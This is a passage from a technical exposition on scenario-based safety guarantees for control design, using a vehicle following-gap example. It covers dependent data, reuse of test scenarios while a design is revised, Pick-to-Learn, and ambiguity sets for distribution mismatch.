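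An exchangeable sequence does support a guarantee about the conditions it was drawn under. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random, such as the one set by the day's weather, and runs were then drawn independently from it. The full scenario guarantee therefore holds for whichever distribution was picked. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) extends this view to mixtures of mixing processes, and argues that only the future of the component the learner is in matters, not the average over all components. That target is reasonable for forecasting but wrong for a fleet, because 459 runs on one dry day provide no evidence about runs in rain.

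The learner does not observe which distribution the data came from, and may want the probability of failure on the next run given the data so far. *Predictive PAC learnability* (2010) shows that a sample size for i.i.d. data can be adapted to this purpose by replacing ε with ε/2 and δ with εδ. If ε and δ both start at 1%, the following gap needs 1,838 runs instead of 459.

If scenarios are stationary but not exchangeable, the guarantee can fail even for the next run. Suppose brakes wear steadily, so the needed gap increases with every run, and a workshop replaces them every 100,000 runs. If the recording starts at a random point in this cycle, the sequence is stationary. But unless the brakes were replaced within the last 459 runs, the next run needs a larger gap than all of those runs did, so the design fails on the next run with probability 99.5%.

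### A preprint that claims dependence costs nothing

Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, proposes to do without mixing altogether. The preprint objects that mixing bounds shrink the sample, that they put the confidence levels of about 1−10⁻⁹ common in scenario optimization out of reach, and that they depend on a coefficient which is hard to estimate. These complaints are largely fair, although fast mixing makes the second one much less serious. Lauer then states that standard sample sizes from learning theory hold unchanged for dependent data. According to the preprint's Theorem 8, any stationary sequence of scenarios gives a V of at most ε with confidence 1−δ once its length reaches

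n = (5/ε) ( D ln(40/ε) + ln(4/δ) )

D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of scenarios for which the possible designs can produce every combination of passes and failures. For a single gap, D is 1, because no gap can pass the harder of two runs and fail the easier one. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives 7,143 runs.

The copied file is a counterexample to the theorem. It meets all the conditions, since it is stationary, the scenario program always has a solution, and the chosen gap covers every row. Yet with 7,143 rows, V exceeds 1% with probability 99%, while the theorem bounds that probability by 1%.

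The error is in a step that works for independent data. The standard proof introduces a ghost sample, which is a second, imaginary data set. If a design passes on all the real data but has a large V, it will probably fail on many ghost points. A coin toss for each position i then decides whether to swap the real point i with the ghost point i. With i.i.d. data, these swaps don't change the joint distribution. But they spread the failures over both sets, so a split with no failures in one set and many in the other must be very rare.

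Lauer builds the ghost sample from independent copies of each single point. The first part of the proof still works, but the swap does not. Suppose the copied value is 50 metres. None of the 7,143 real rows fails, and about 3,570 of the ghost points do. After the swaps, each set mixes copies and fresh values and has around 1,790 failures. The proof correctly shows that a lopsided split of failures is rare after swapping, but then applies this to the original data, where a lopsided split is normal. Lauer justifies the step by noting that the difference between a real point and its ghost is symmetric. That is true of each pair alone, but the step requires this symmetry to hold for all pairs jointly.

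Mohri and Rostamizadeh use the same swap without this problem. They first replace the real blocks with independent ones, then exchange whole blocks. The replacement weakens their guarantee by an amount that depends on β(a).

A second group of results in the preprint relies on an inequality for dependent variables that has the same form as the one for independent variables. This inequality is false. If a fair coin toss is copied n times, the average of the copies is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the inequality implies that the probability of an average above 0.9 approaches 0 as n grows. The preprint's other sample size for scenario programs depends on this inequality, so it also fails.

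A November 2025 copy of the preprint in HAL, a French open archive, is still the version of 20 March 2023, and its cover has no notice of correction or withdrawal. The counterexample does not affect Lauer (2023), *Margin-based scenario approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, a separate paper that assumes independent scenarios and that *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* accepted in 2024. The preprint also does not claim to extend the sharper convex bounds of Campi and Garatti, whose proof, according to Lauer, relies heavily on independence. Any repair has to add an assumption that excludes the copied file in the counterexample.

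### Faster rates and single-trajectory methods

In some learning problems, correlation weakens the guarantee only slightly. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, study predictors that minimise squared error on mixing data. Typical bounds for this problem divide the sample size by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the process's state barely depends on where it started. Ziemann and colleagues move the direct effect of mixing into an additive term that shrinks faster than the rest, so on a long enough trajectory the main term no longer has its sample size reduced in this way. Their result holds when two ways of measuring the size of a prediction function agree closely enough across the class. Linear regression with well-behaved noise meets this condition, as do certain classes of smooth functions.

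The following gap has no such remedy. In the sticky sequence, the exact probability shrinks by a factor of 1−0.1ε per moment instead of 1−ε, so ten moments are worth about one independent run, however long the trajectory. The gap depends on a single extreme run, and repeating an old value gives no new chance of finding a larger one.

Learning is also possible for some processes that do not mix but whose starting point loses influence over time. For example, suppose each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, chosen by a coin toss. If two copies receive the same tosses, the distance between them halves at every step, so the starting point soon hardly matters. But β(k) is 1 for every k, because the later binary digits of the current value preserve the starting point exactly. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) derives learning rates for contractive processes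 of this kind, including ones that cannot reach every state or that move in cycles, under regularity conditions on the class of models.

Control engineers have another way to use a single trajectory, which replaces sampling with assumptions about the dynamics. Suppose a vehicle's speed follows v⁺ = a·v + b·u, where u is the brake command and nothing else acts on the speed. Two time steps are enough to solve for a and b if the two pairs (v, u) are not proportional, even though the second step depends on the first. But if the driver never brakes, b remains unknown after any number of steps. The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation, which Willems' fundamental lemma makes precise.

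*Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) compares the two approaches. The scenario approach may need millions of separate trajectories, but it applies to general nonlinear systems whose behaviour changes at a limited rate. Trajectory-based methods can work with one trajectory, but mostly for restricted classes such as polynomial systems, and usually with disturbances that stay within a bound. Real disturbances may exceed the bound, and planning for the worst case within it can be very conservative. In one of Lavaei's case studies, no controller is safe against every disturbance within the bound.

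Lavaei's own method finds a controller that keeps that system safe over a finite period with a stated probability. It averages several recordings with the same starting point and inputs, then searches for a function of the state that is low where the system starts, high in the unsafe region, and unlikely to rise far as the system runs. The engineer must supply a list of polynomial terms that contains the true dynamics, and upper limits on the mean and covariance of the noise. Data points within a recording may depend on each other, but the method still assumes that the noise is i.i.d. across time steps. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps would violate this assumption unless the engineer made the wind part of the state.

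## Reusing scenarios while the design is revised

Engineers rarely keep their first design. They test it, revise it based on where it failed, and test it again, often on the same runs because new ones are expensive. But a test is informative only if the design does not depend on the runs used, and after the first revision the design depends on the runs that guided it.

A gap rule whose violation probability V is just over 1% passes 459 fresh runs about 1% of the time (0.99^459). If an engineer tries 100 such rules on the same 459 runs and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)^100, or 63%.

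Reusing the runs is safe when the design is a single fixed gap. Any gap that covers all 459 runs is at least as long as the largest gap needed in any of them, so the original guarantee still holds however often the engineer has changed the setting. Reuse can invalidate the guarantee when a rule sets the gap from the speed, the road surface, the weather and the vehicle ahead, because two such rules can fail on quite different runs.

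### Counting the designs that could have been tested

If the engineer writes down all 100 rules before seeing any runs, the repair takes only about twice as many runs as a single rule needs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad rule passes is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 100 × 0.99^N, even if the failures overlap. This sum falls below 1% at 917 runs.

The union bound does not cover revisions that an engineer chooses after seeing the last result. Suppose the first rule fails in 5% of all runs, and therefore in about 46 of the 917. The engineer adds an exception for each of those 46, with a longer gap at exactly that speed, temperature and distance. The second rule passes all 917 runs, but its V is still 5%. The engineer has tested only two rules, but the second depended on which runs failed, and other data would have led to a different one. The union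 bound has to include every rule that the engineer might have tested, and here there are infinitely many.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this into a theorem. If the feedback can take only K different values, and any fixed next step goes wrong with probability at most β, then a next step chosen from the feedback goes wrong with probability at most Kβ. The amount of feedback therefore matters more than the number of rounds:

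- An engineer who hears only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, can reach the hundredth rule in only one way, through 99 failures. There are just 100 possible rules, so 917 runs are still enough.
- An engineer who carries on after a pass, looking for shorter gaps, could be testing any of 2^99 rules in the hundredth round. Covering all the rounds takes 7,355 runs.
- An engineer who sees the failed runs themselves gets no useful bound from this count.

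Alternatively, the engineer can collect enough runs to get a guarantee for a whole family of rules at once. For the speed-dependent gap a + b·v, the standard sample size from learning theory is 11,290 independent runs. With 99% confidence, any choice of a and b that covers all of these runs then has a V of at most 1%, no matter how many times the engineer revises the design. Richer families require more runs. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) consider such bounds too loose for safety-critical design.

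### New runs for every round

Fresh runs remove the dependence on earlier tests, but if every round has its own 1% chance of passing a bad rule, the chance of passing at least one can still reach 63% over 100 rounds. The engineer can instead give round k the share β/(k(k+1)) of the confidence parameter. These shares never add up to more than β, so the engineer does not have to fix the number of rounds beforehand. With both limits at 1%, the first round needs 528 runs, the tenth 926 and the hundredth 1,376. All 100 rounds use about 119,000 runs, although old test runs can be added to the design data.

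*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shrinks the confidence parameter this way each round and reports that the number of scenarios grows only slowly. Its scenarios are simulated noise, which usually takes little computation to generate, whereas running 119,000 braking episodes on a test track would be infeasible.

The shrinking shares are unnecessary if the design procedure itself never changes. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, alternates a small design problem with a validation test:

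1. Draw N fresh scenarios and solve the scenario program.
2. Draw a further set of test scenarios and count the violations. If their share is at most ε′, a level set somewhat below ε, return the design. Otherwise start again with new scenarios.

Every round is an independent copy of the first, so the returned design is distributed like a first-round design that passed. The probability that it is bad is the probability that a first-round design is bad and passes, divided by the probability that a first-round design passes. This ratio does not grow with the number of rounds. But if the engineer alters the controller after a failed test, the rounds are no longer independent copies and the calculation does not apply.

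In one of Calafiore's examples, a control problem with 11 decision variables, ε is 0.5% and β is 10⁻¹². Solving it in a single optimisation takes 10,440 scenarios and 2,790 seconds. The repetitive method used 2,000 design scenarios and 63,000 test scenarios per round, and took 224 seconds on average. Over 100 trials it needed 1.27 rounds on average and never more than four. It was twelve times faster because checking a scenario takes much less computation than optimising over it. However, even a single round used six times as many scenarios, so the method suits engineers who have a simulator but little computing time, and is of little use when data are scarce.

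Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, shows that Calafiore's bounds are exact only for one class of problems, and derives tighter ones for the rest. Cannon also finds that leaving scenarios out of a design at random gives a better guarantee than leaving out the ones that most reduce performance, because the second choice depends on the results.

Some tasks repeat, such as replanning a robot's path whenever the obstacles move. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, use the violation probabilities of earlier solutions to learn how many scenarios the next solution needs. They acknowledge that measuring those probabilities usually takes extra samples, which their analysis leaves out.

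If there is only one round of validation, the engineer can combine its results with information from the design step. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, give a single bound that uses the number of design samples, the number of support constraints and the number of failures in an independent validation set. In a room-temperature example, this bound needed far fewer samples than earlier methods. It assumes that nobody redesigns the controller in response to the validation failures.

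### Stopping when the solution is simple enough

The sample size for a convex program with d variables allows for d support constraints, but many solutions have fewer. *An incremental scenario approach for building energy management with uncertain occupancy* (2019) applies a scheme by Garatti and Campi that takes advantage of this. The engineer fixes increasing sample sizes N₀, N₁, …, N_d in advance, solves the problem with N₀ scenarios and stops if there are no support constraints. Otherwise, the engineer adds scenarios to reach a total of N₁, solves again and stops if there is at most one support constraint. The limit rises by one at each stage, and each stage keeps all the earlier scenarios.

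The engineer has fixed both the sizes and the stopping rule beforehand, and has chosen the sizes so that β covers every stage at which the procedure might stop. This distinguishes the procedure from the forbidden practice of adding runs until the answer looks good. Such sizes exist because a small count rarely occurs together with a large V. In Garatti and Campi's two-variable counterexample, if there are 20 scenarios and the rarer of the two kinds of constraint has probability 10%, the misleading count of one occurs in only about two draws in 10¹⁸.

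*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) extends the scheme to a class of non-convex problems, using an upper limit on the count in place of the exact count. The count can be hard to obtain even for convex problems. *Scen-Opt*, the toolbox for convex scenario programs, may overestimate it when several constraints meet in an unusual way. The bound is then looser but still valid.

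### Pick-to-Learn

Neural networks and most other modern controllers have no convenient limit on the number of scenarios that shape them. Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues adapt from machine learning to control, imposes one by choosing the training data itself:

1. Start with some initial design and an empty training set T.
2. Test the current design on every run outside T. If all of them pass, stop.
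3. Otherwise move the run with the worst failure into T, redesign from T alone, and go back to step 2.

The bound on V depends on the final size of T. Suppose T ends up with ten runs. The final design can be rebuilt from those ten using the design algorithm, so the other N − 10 act as a test, as the other 458 runs do for the fixed gap. But the ten were not fixed in advance, so we take a union bound over all possible sets of ten, which gives C(N,10)(1−ε)^(N−10). With both limits at 1%, this requires about 7,900 runs.

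Pick-to-Learn needs far fewer because of what Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, call the preference property. If the procedure selects T from the full data, it must also select T from any smaller data set that still contains T. Pick-to-Learn has this property because a run outside T was never the worst failure at any step, so deleting it changes none of the choices. If T has k runs, V is at most the ε that solves

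C(N,k) (1−ε)^(N−k) = (β/N) × sum from m = k to N−1 of C(m,k) (1−ε)^(m−k)

With k = 10 and both limits at 1%, about 2,480 runs are enough. For the fixed gap, Pick-to-Learn stops with one run in T, the one that needed the largest gap, and the formula requires 896 runs instead of 459. The extra runs are needed because the theorem applies to any design algorithm.

Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that no better bound can hold for every procedure with the preference property. Their proof uses an artificial procedure that picks from random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten numbers and 95% confidence, the procedure keeps all ten in about 95% of data sets, and the bound is then 100%, which rules nothing out. It violates the bound in almost all the other data sets. A real design method can still have a better bound, as the fixed gap does.

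Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that had to reach a target in gusty wind while avoiding unsafe areas. The conventional approach builds a set of models that contains the true system with high confidence, then designs for the worst of them. With Pick-to-Learn, they used the same design method but set its internal confidence to only 50%, because the certificate no longer depended on it. With 50 recorded wind sequences and an overall confidence of 99.2%, the certified success probability averaged 64% for Pick-to-Learn and 38% for the conventional approach. Pick-to-Learn also produced better controllers, especially when there were few recordings.

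A second experiment used Pick-to-Learn to enclose the states in which an oscillating system might end up. The method built a region from 2,000 simulated end states and gave an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on how often a new end state would fall outside it. This bound averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions. Two methods that hold back part of the data for calibration or testing needed regions about 12–13% larger to get the same guarantee. The bounds are less precise on small data sets. With 128 samples in a simple control problem, the average bound was 29.4%, while the true failure rate was 16.4%.

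The guarantee also covers some choices that the engineer makes after seeing the results. Paccagnan and colleagues let the procedure run through every possible size of T and count the failures left outside T at each stage. The engineer may then pick any stage and set k to the number of runs in T plus the number of remaining failures. Allowing this choice requires a union bound over the N stages, which for k = 10 raises the requirement from about 2,480 runs to about 3,750.

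Changing the design algorithm after seeing the certificate, then running Pick-to-Learn again on the same data, is ordinary reuse, and the stated confidence has to account for it. Paccagnan and colleagues make this adjustment for a rival method. They try nine ways of splitting the data for that method, keep the best, and point out that this lowers its formal confidence from 99% to 91%.

Step 2 also assumes that testing every run is practical. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts the method to active learning by ranking the runs approximately, and uses a separate calibration step to account for ranking errors.

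### A test set that answers with noise

Pick-to-Learn needs an automatic design procedure. A human analyst who wants to keep asking questions about one data set can instead use the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, which follows their earlier work in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The analyst works freely with a training set but never sees the holdout set, and submits each question to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the average results on the two sets. If the averages are close, the algorithm only confirms the training result. Otherwise, it returns a value with random noise added.

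The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one data point barely changes the probability of any answer. An engineer could not use such answers to write exceptions for 46 particular runs. The number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

The reusable holdout is poorly suited to certifying a 1% violation probability. It estimates an average to within some margin, and a margin of one percentage point would not separate a V of 0.5% from one of 1.4%. Even keeping the error below one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 56 million runs, by a general theorem for differentially private algorithms that Dwork and colleagues use. The method is better suited to comparing the accuracy of classifiers, where an error of a few points matters less.

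Their second method, SparseValidate, fits scenario tests more closely. It answers yes or no, and relies on the fact that an answer the analyst expected reveals little. Suppose an engineer uses separate training runs to predict whether each new gap rule will pass, and stops testing at the sixth wrong prediction. Counting the possible histories shows that about 3,930 test runs are enough for 1,000 pass-or-fail tests, with both limits at 1%. Without the stopping rule, the same counting argument would require about 69,000 runs.

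### Adding the failures that a search discovers

Many engineers search for failures and redesign until they find no more. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a systematic version of this, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a design that works at a finite set of points. A verifier, usually a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints, then searches the whole domain for a point where the design fails. If it finds one, that point is added to the set and the learner tries again. If the verifier proves that no failure exists, the design is correct everywhere in the model and needs no scenario guarantee. If the engineer runs out of time first, they have repaired the design many times but don't know how often it still fails.

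The discovered failures cannot count towards N, because the search did not draw them from the sampling distribution. Suppose an engineer has 459 random runs, adds 500 failures from a search, and finds a rule that handles them all. Putting N = 959 into the formula for a single gap would give a risk level of 0.48%, but the 500 extra cases are not evidence of how common any situation is. They might all be icy bends, and so would not test the rule on a clear motorway.

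Extra cases can weaken the guarantee from the random runs. This can't happen with a fixed gap, because another case can only lengthen it. But with the speed-dependent gap a + b·v, a failure at high speed may lead the optimizer to raise b and lower a. The new rule still covers every sampled run, but it leaves a shorter gap at low speeds, which may raise V. If the engineer had chosen the extra case before drawing the runs, it would be one more fixed limit on the design, and the theorem would still apply. But a case found by attacking a design based on those runs depends on them, so the theorem no longer applies.

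The bound still holds if a fixed rule selects the failures from a single i.i.d. pool, as in Pick-to-Learn. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) likewise trains a neural certificate on sampled trajectories and, during training, records a subset that is enough to reproduce the result. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) builds its subset from the samples on which the current certificate performs worst. In both cases the designer responds to failures repeatedly, and the bound accounts for this through the size of the subset.

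An outside search can still be part of such a procedure. Paccagnan and colleagues place no restriction on the algorithm that turns T into a design, so it may call a solver and fix any problems the solver finds. But it must follow fixed rules and use no runs outside T, and N still counts only the runs in the pool. If the search fixes problems that would otherwise have shown up in the pool, T stays smaller and the bound improves.

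The simplest protection for an engineer who revises designs by hand is to set aside 459 runs and test only the final rule on them. If that rule fails, the engineer can add the runs to the design data, but the next test needs new runs and a smaller share of β.

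## Guarantees that cover a set of distributions

New runs on dry roads still don't cover rain, and often nobody knows how much rain the vehicle will encounter. But the engineer may be able to list the distributions that deployment could follow and require a gap that is long enough under each.

Let V_Q be the violation probability of a design when its runs follow the distribution Q. An ordinary chance constraint limits this probability for a single distribution. An ambiguous chance constraint limits it for a whole ambiguity set:

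V_Q ≤ ε for every Q in the ambiguity set

The word "ambiguous" comes from decision theory, where ambiguity means uncertainty about a distribution. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005) point out in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems* that planning for the worst distribution in a set has a long history in stochastic programming, but they credit their own earlier work with introducing this form of the problem explicitly.

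The choice of set matters a great deal. Suppose the engineer knows only that the needed gap lies between 0 and 150 metres. The set then includes a distribution in which every run needs 150 metres, so no shorter gap will do. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) shows more generally that when only the ranges of independent random quantities are known, the ambiguous chance constraint becomes the robust optimization requirement that the constraint hold in every possible case.

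Knowing the averages as well can help a lot when the quantity of interest is a sum of many independent terms. The sum of 100 independent errors, each between −1 and 1, can be as large as 100. If each error averages zero, a bound from Nemirovski and Shapiro implies that the sum exceeds about 30 with probability at most 1%. The average does not help with a single needed gap. With a mean of 10 metres, one run in 15 could still need 150 metres while the others need none, and any gap below 150 metres would fail 6.7% of the time.

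### Keeping the samples and lowering the risk level

The simplest repair leaves the sampling alone. The engineer goes on drawing runs from one distribution P, the nominal distribution, but aims for a smaller risk level ε′ there. This level has to be so small that any event with probability at most ε′ under P has probability at most ε under every distribution in the set. Heinlein and colleagues call the largest such ε′ the perturbed risk level. The guarantee then takes two steps:

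1. By the ordinary scenario theorem, V_P is at most ε′ with confidence 1−β.
2. Failure is an event, so whenever V_P is at most ε′, V_Q is at most ε for every Q in the set.

Only the first step involves chance, so a single draw of scenarios covers all the distributions at once, and the engineer doesn't have to divide β among them. How the engineer calculates ε′ depends on how they bound the difference between P and Q.

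One option is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between an event's probability under P and under Q. Since failure is an event, V_Q is at most V_P + τ, so ε′ is ε − τ. In the following-gap example, with ε and β at 1%, a τ of 0.5% lowers ε′ to 0.5% and raises the number of runs from 459 to 919. A τ of 0.9% lowers ε′ to 0.1% and raises the number of runs to 4,603.

If τ is 1% or more, no number of runs is enough. Whatever gap the engineer picks, the set contains a deployment in which 1% of the harmless runs are replaced by runs that need a longer gap. More sampling cannot rule this out, because the samples come from P and the extra failures occur only under Q.

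The other option is a density-ratio bound M, meaning that no event is more than M times as probable under Q as under P. Then V_Q is at most M times V_P, and ε′ is ε/M, a rule that Heinlein and colleagues trace to Nemirovski and Shapiro. With M = 4, the engineer aims for 0.25% and needs 1,840 runs instead of 459. The speed-dependent gap, which has two variables, needs about 2,650 instead of 662. For any finite M, a finite number of runs is enough.

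The vehicle must also keep a longer gap to get the extra safety. If needed gaps follow the earlier dry-road distribution, the largest of 459 values averages 67 metres and the largest of 1,840 averages 81 metres. Each further doubling of M doubles the number of runs and adds about 7 metres to this average.

For example, M could be 4 if 10% of the sampled runs were wet and the vehicle may be deployed in a city where up to 40% are wet. If wet runs there have the same distribution as the sampled wet runs, and likewise for dry runs, no event is more than four times as probable in deployment as in the sample. The total variation distance can reach 30 percentage points, the largest possible change in the probability of a wet road, so the first rule is useless here.

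The second rule works but is cautious. If rain doubles the needed gaps, as before, the 55-metre gap fails on 1% of the sampled mix and 2.8% of the wettest one. The failure rate rises by a factor of less than 4 because some failures happen on dry roads, which are rarer in the wettest mix. The ε/M rule has to cover a deployment in which every kind of failure becomes four times as common.

### When M is infinite

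Suppose it never snowed while the engineer was collecting runs, but it sometimes snows in deployment. Snow then has probability zero under P and a positive probability under Q. No finite multiple of zero is positive, so M is infinite and ε/M is zero. The data would look the same even if the vehicle failed on every snowy run. Heinlein and colleagues therefore assume that anything possible in deployment is also possible under the nominal distribution.

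M can be infinite even when sampling could produce every scenario that occurs in deployment. In the rain example, any needed gap is possible on a dry road, but very long gaps are much rarer there than on a wet one. The ratio of the wet density to the dry density, ½e^(x/20) for a gap of x metres, therefore grows without limit. The ratio of the dry density to the wet density never exceeds 2, so an engineer who samples only wet runs can cover dry roads, and every mixture of dry and wet, with M = 2 and 919 runs. Heinlein and colleagues state that, for distributions with unlimited range, the nominal distribution has to be the one with the longest tail.

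The total variation rule can handle snow, provided that snow is rare enough, and it can be combined with the ratio rule. Let τ be the probability in deployment of everything that sampling missed, and let M bound the ratio of deployment to sampling probability for the rest. Then V_Q ≤ M·V_P + τ, even if the vehicle fails whenever it snows. If it snows on 0.2% of runs and M = 4 otherwise, keeping V_Q within 1% requires V_P to be at most 0.2%, which takes 2,301 runs. If it snows on 1% of runs, τ uses up the whole 1% and leaves no allowance for ordinary failures.

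### Which distances survive at low risk levels

Heinlein and colleagues compared five ways of measuring the difference between distributions. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they searched for the nominal normal distribution that could cover all 25 with the smallest ambiguity set, then calculated the perturbed risk level for an ε of 1%.

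With the density ratio (the paper's "relative variation distance"), the best M was 2.05 and the adjusted level was 0.49%. The χ² distance, based on the squared difference between the densities, gave a level of 0.03%. Total variation, the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence gave zero, so no amount of sampling would give a guarantee with these three. In the following-gap example, 0.49% corresponds to about 940 runs and 0.03% to about 15,000. The density ratio gave the best level for every ε below 40%.

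This happens for total variation because the distance needed to cover all 25 distributions was 0.24, far above 1%. More generally, a bound on the density ratio limits each event's probability to a fixed multiple of its original value, so rare events stay rare. The other measures allow a larger relative increase for rarer events.

The comparison makes the density ratio look somewhat better than it is. Its nominal distribution needs a longer tail than all 25, so its standard deviation is 2.03, compared with 1.48 to 1.75 for the others. An engineer who samples from it sees larger disturbances and designs more cautiously even before adjusting ε. Some of the caution needed for robustness therefore comes from the samples instead of the risk level. The resulting design is still more useful than one without a guarantee.

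A zero in this comparison means that the smallest total-variation set around the 25 distributions contains others, many of them strange, that nobody can cover at 1%. The 25 themselves may still be possible to cover. If the engineer cares only about those, a measure that adds fewer other distributions is better.

The value of 2.05 is also specific to those 25 distributions. A normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 is at the edge of the ranges that Heinlein and colleagues used, but their formula gives it a density ratio to the nominal distribution of more than 10. The ratio gets that high only far out in the tail, where hardly any runs fall. A limit that just meets the adjusted level under the nominal distribution has a violation probability of about 1.4% under this one, instead of the guaranteed 1%. M depends on the worst ratio, so it can jump when the actual risk has barely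 changed. Treating the far tail as a small separate probability, like the snow, avoids the jump.

### A test on a controller

Heinlein and colleagues also tried the ε/M rule on a small control problem with two state variables and a controller that plans two steps ahead. The designer believes that the two components of the disturbance are uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2. In reality, both components always exceed 0.1 in absolute value, so every disturbance falls in one of the four corners of the square. The corners make up a quarter of the square's area, which gives M = 4 and a total variation distance of 75%.

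Each of 800 repetitions drew 1,000 scenarios from the assumed distribution, computed a plan, and measured the plan's violation probability on 40,000 simulated trajectories with the real disturbances. If the assumed distribution matched the real one, the average violation probability should be at most 2/1,001, or 0.2%, because the plan has two decision variables. The ε/M rule raises this limit to about 0.8%. The measured average was slightly below the raised limit, and the histogram of the 800 violation probabilities had the predicted shape.

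The rule was therefore only slightly conservative here, unlike in the rain example. This is partly because Heinlein and colleagues chose the real disturbances to estimate the worst case, putting all the probability at the edges of the range, where a controller is most likely to fail. With a milder mismatch and the same M, the bound would have looked looser. They also applied each plan without correcting it between steps, whereas a controller in use would normally measure the state and plan again.

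### Requiring a margin around every scenario

Both rules ignore how similar two different runs are. Suppose a simulator rounds every needed gap to the nearest metre. Real gaps are almost never whole numbers, so M is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Yet rounding changes each gap by at most half a metre, and an engineer could allow for this by adding half a metre to the design.

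Erdoğan and Iyengar use the Prohorov metric, which allows for such small shifts. Two distributions are within a distance r of each other if, for every event B,

Q(B) ≤ P(B^r) + r

where B^r contains everything within a distance r of B. Equivalently, one can pair deployment runs with nominal runs so that at most a fraction r of the pairs lie more than r apart (strictly, this may take a value very slightly above r). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, notes that the metric takes values between 0 and 1, and that its version for a single variable has a name of its own, the Lévy metric.

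The same number r limits both a distance and a probability, so the unit of length matters. If lengths are measured in metres, an r of 0.005 would allow shifts of only 5 millimetres. In units of 100 metres, it allows shifts of up to half a metre, with larger shifts in at most 0.5% of runs. This is enough to cover the rounding.

The repair is to enforce the requirement throughout a ball of radius r around each sampled scenario. For the following gap, this means adding half a metre to the largest of the N sampled values. If a deployment run needs a larger gap than that, then either its nominal partner needs more than the largest sampled value, or the two runs are among the 0.5% of pairs that lie more than half a metre apart. V_Q is therefore at most 0.5% plus the probability that a nominal run needs more than the largest sampled value. The engineer has to reduce that probability to 0.5%, which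 takes 919 runs.

For convex programs in general, Erdoğan and Iyengar replaced ε with ε − r in an early sample-size formula by Calafiore and Campi. For the single gap, that formula requires 4,241 runs, because it predates the exact bound. As with total variation, there is no guarantee when ε is at or below r. Wasserstein ambiguity sets are also defined by moving probability over a distance, but they limit the average distance.

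Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024) object in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* that this program is intractable in general. A ball contains infinitely many points, so each sampled constraint becomes infinitely many. Erdoğan and Iyengar maintain that one can solve such problems efficiently by choosing a suitable norm to measure distance.

Who is right depends on the requirement. For the fixed gap, checking the whole ball amounts to requiring an extra half metre. If the constraint is linear in the uncertain quantities, its worst value on the ball also has a simple formula. But if a neural network computes the vehicle's response, finding the worst point near each of the 919 scenarios is a hard verification problem.

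Erdoğan and Iyengar's report describes another hard case, in which the designer makes some decisions only after the uncertainty has resolved. For instance, a network operator builds capacity first and routes traffic later. Checking whether a first decision works for the whole ball is then NP-complete in general, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Their algorithm avoids this only by assuming that the designer has an explicit list of the corner points of a certain polytope, and they call that assumption serious.

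Madhusudanarao and Singh respond by changing the ambiguity set. They assume a density-ratio bound M and sample scenarios from the nominal distribution P, with one ordinary constraint per scenario. Their proof uses rejection sampling, which accepts each scenario with a probability proportional to the ratio of its densities under Q and P. On average it accepts one scenario in M, and the accepted scenarios are independent draws from Q. If the engineer collects enough scenarios, then with high probability enough are accepted for an ordinary guarantee under Q. The engineer doesn't have to carry out the rejection or know Q, because a design that satisfies the constraints for all the scenarios also satisfies them for the accepted ones.

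With M = 4 and both limits at 1%, this argument requires about 2,430 runs for the following gap, compared with 1,840 for the ε/M rule. The argument is sound if the guarantee for the surviving runs covers every design that passes them, as in bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Madhusudanarao and Singh extend it to scenario bounds, which cover only the optimal design. The argument is weaker there because the rejected runs can change which design is optimal, as extra cases can for the speed-dependent gap. Their conclusion is still correct for convex programs because it follows directly from the ε/M rule. That rule also covers all the distributions with the same draw, while their statement concerns each distribution separately.

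The resulting program is easy to solve, but it covers a different kind of mismatch. A density-ratio set suits an engineer who expects deployment to contain the same situations as the sampled scenarios, in different proportions. It excludes the rounded simulator, for which M is infinite, so an engineer who expects small errors everywhere still needs the Prohorov ball.

### Where the numbers could come from

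All these guarantees require a value for τ, M or r, and deployment data are seldom much help in finding one. To show that τ is below 0.5%, the engineer would have to rule out rare new situations, but if it snows on 0.5% of deployment runs, a sample of 459 runs has a 10% chance of containing no snow. An engineer who has 459 independent deployment runs can instead design or test the gap on them directly, without τ. When the mismatch comes from a simulator, engineers can sometimes measure parts of it separately.

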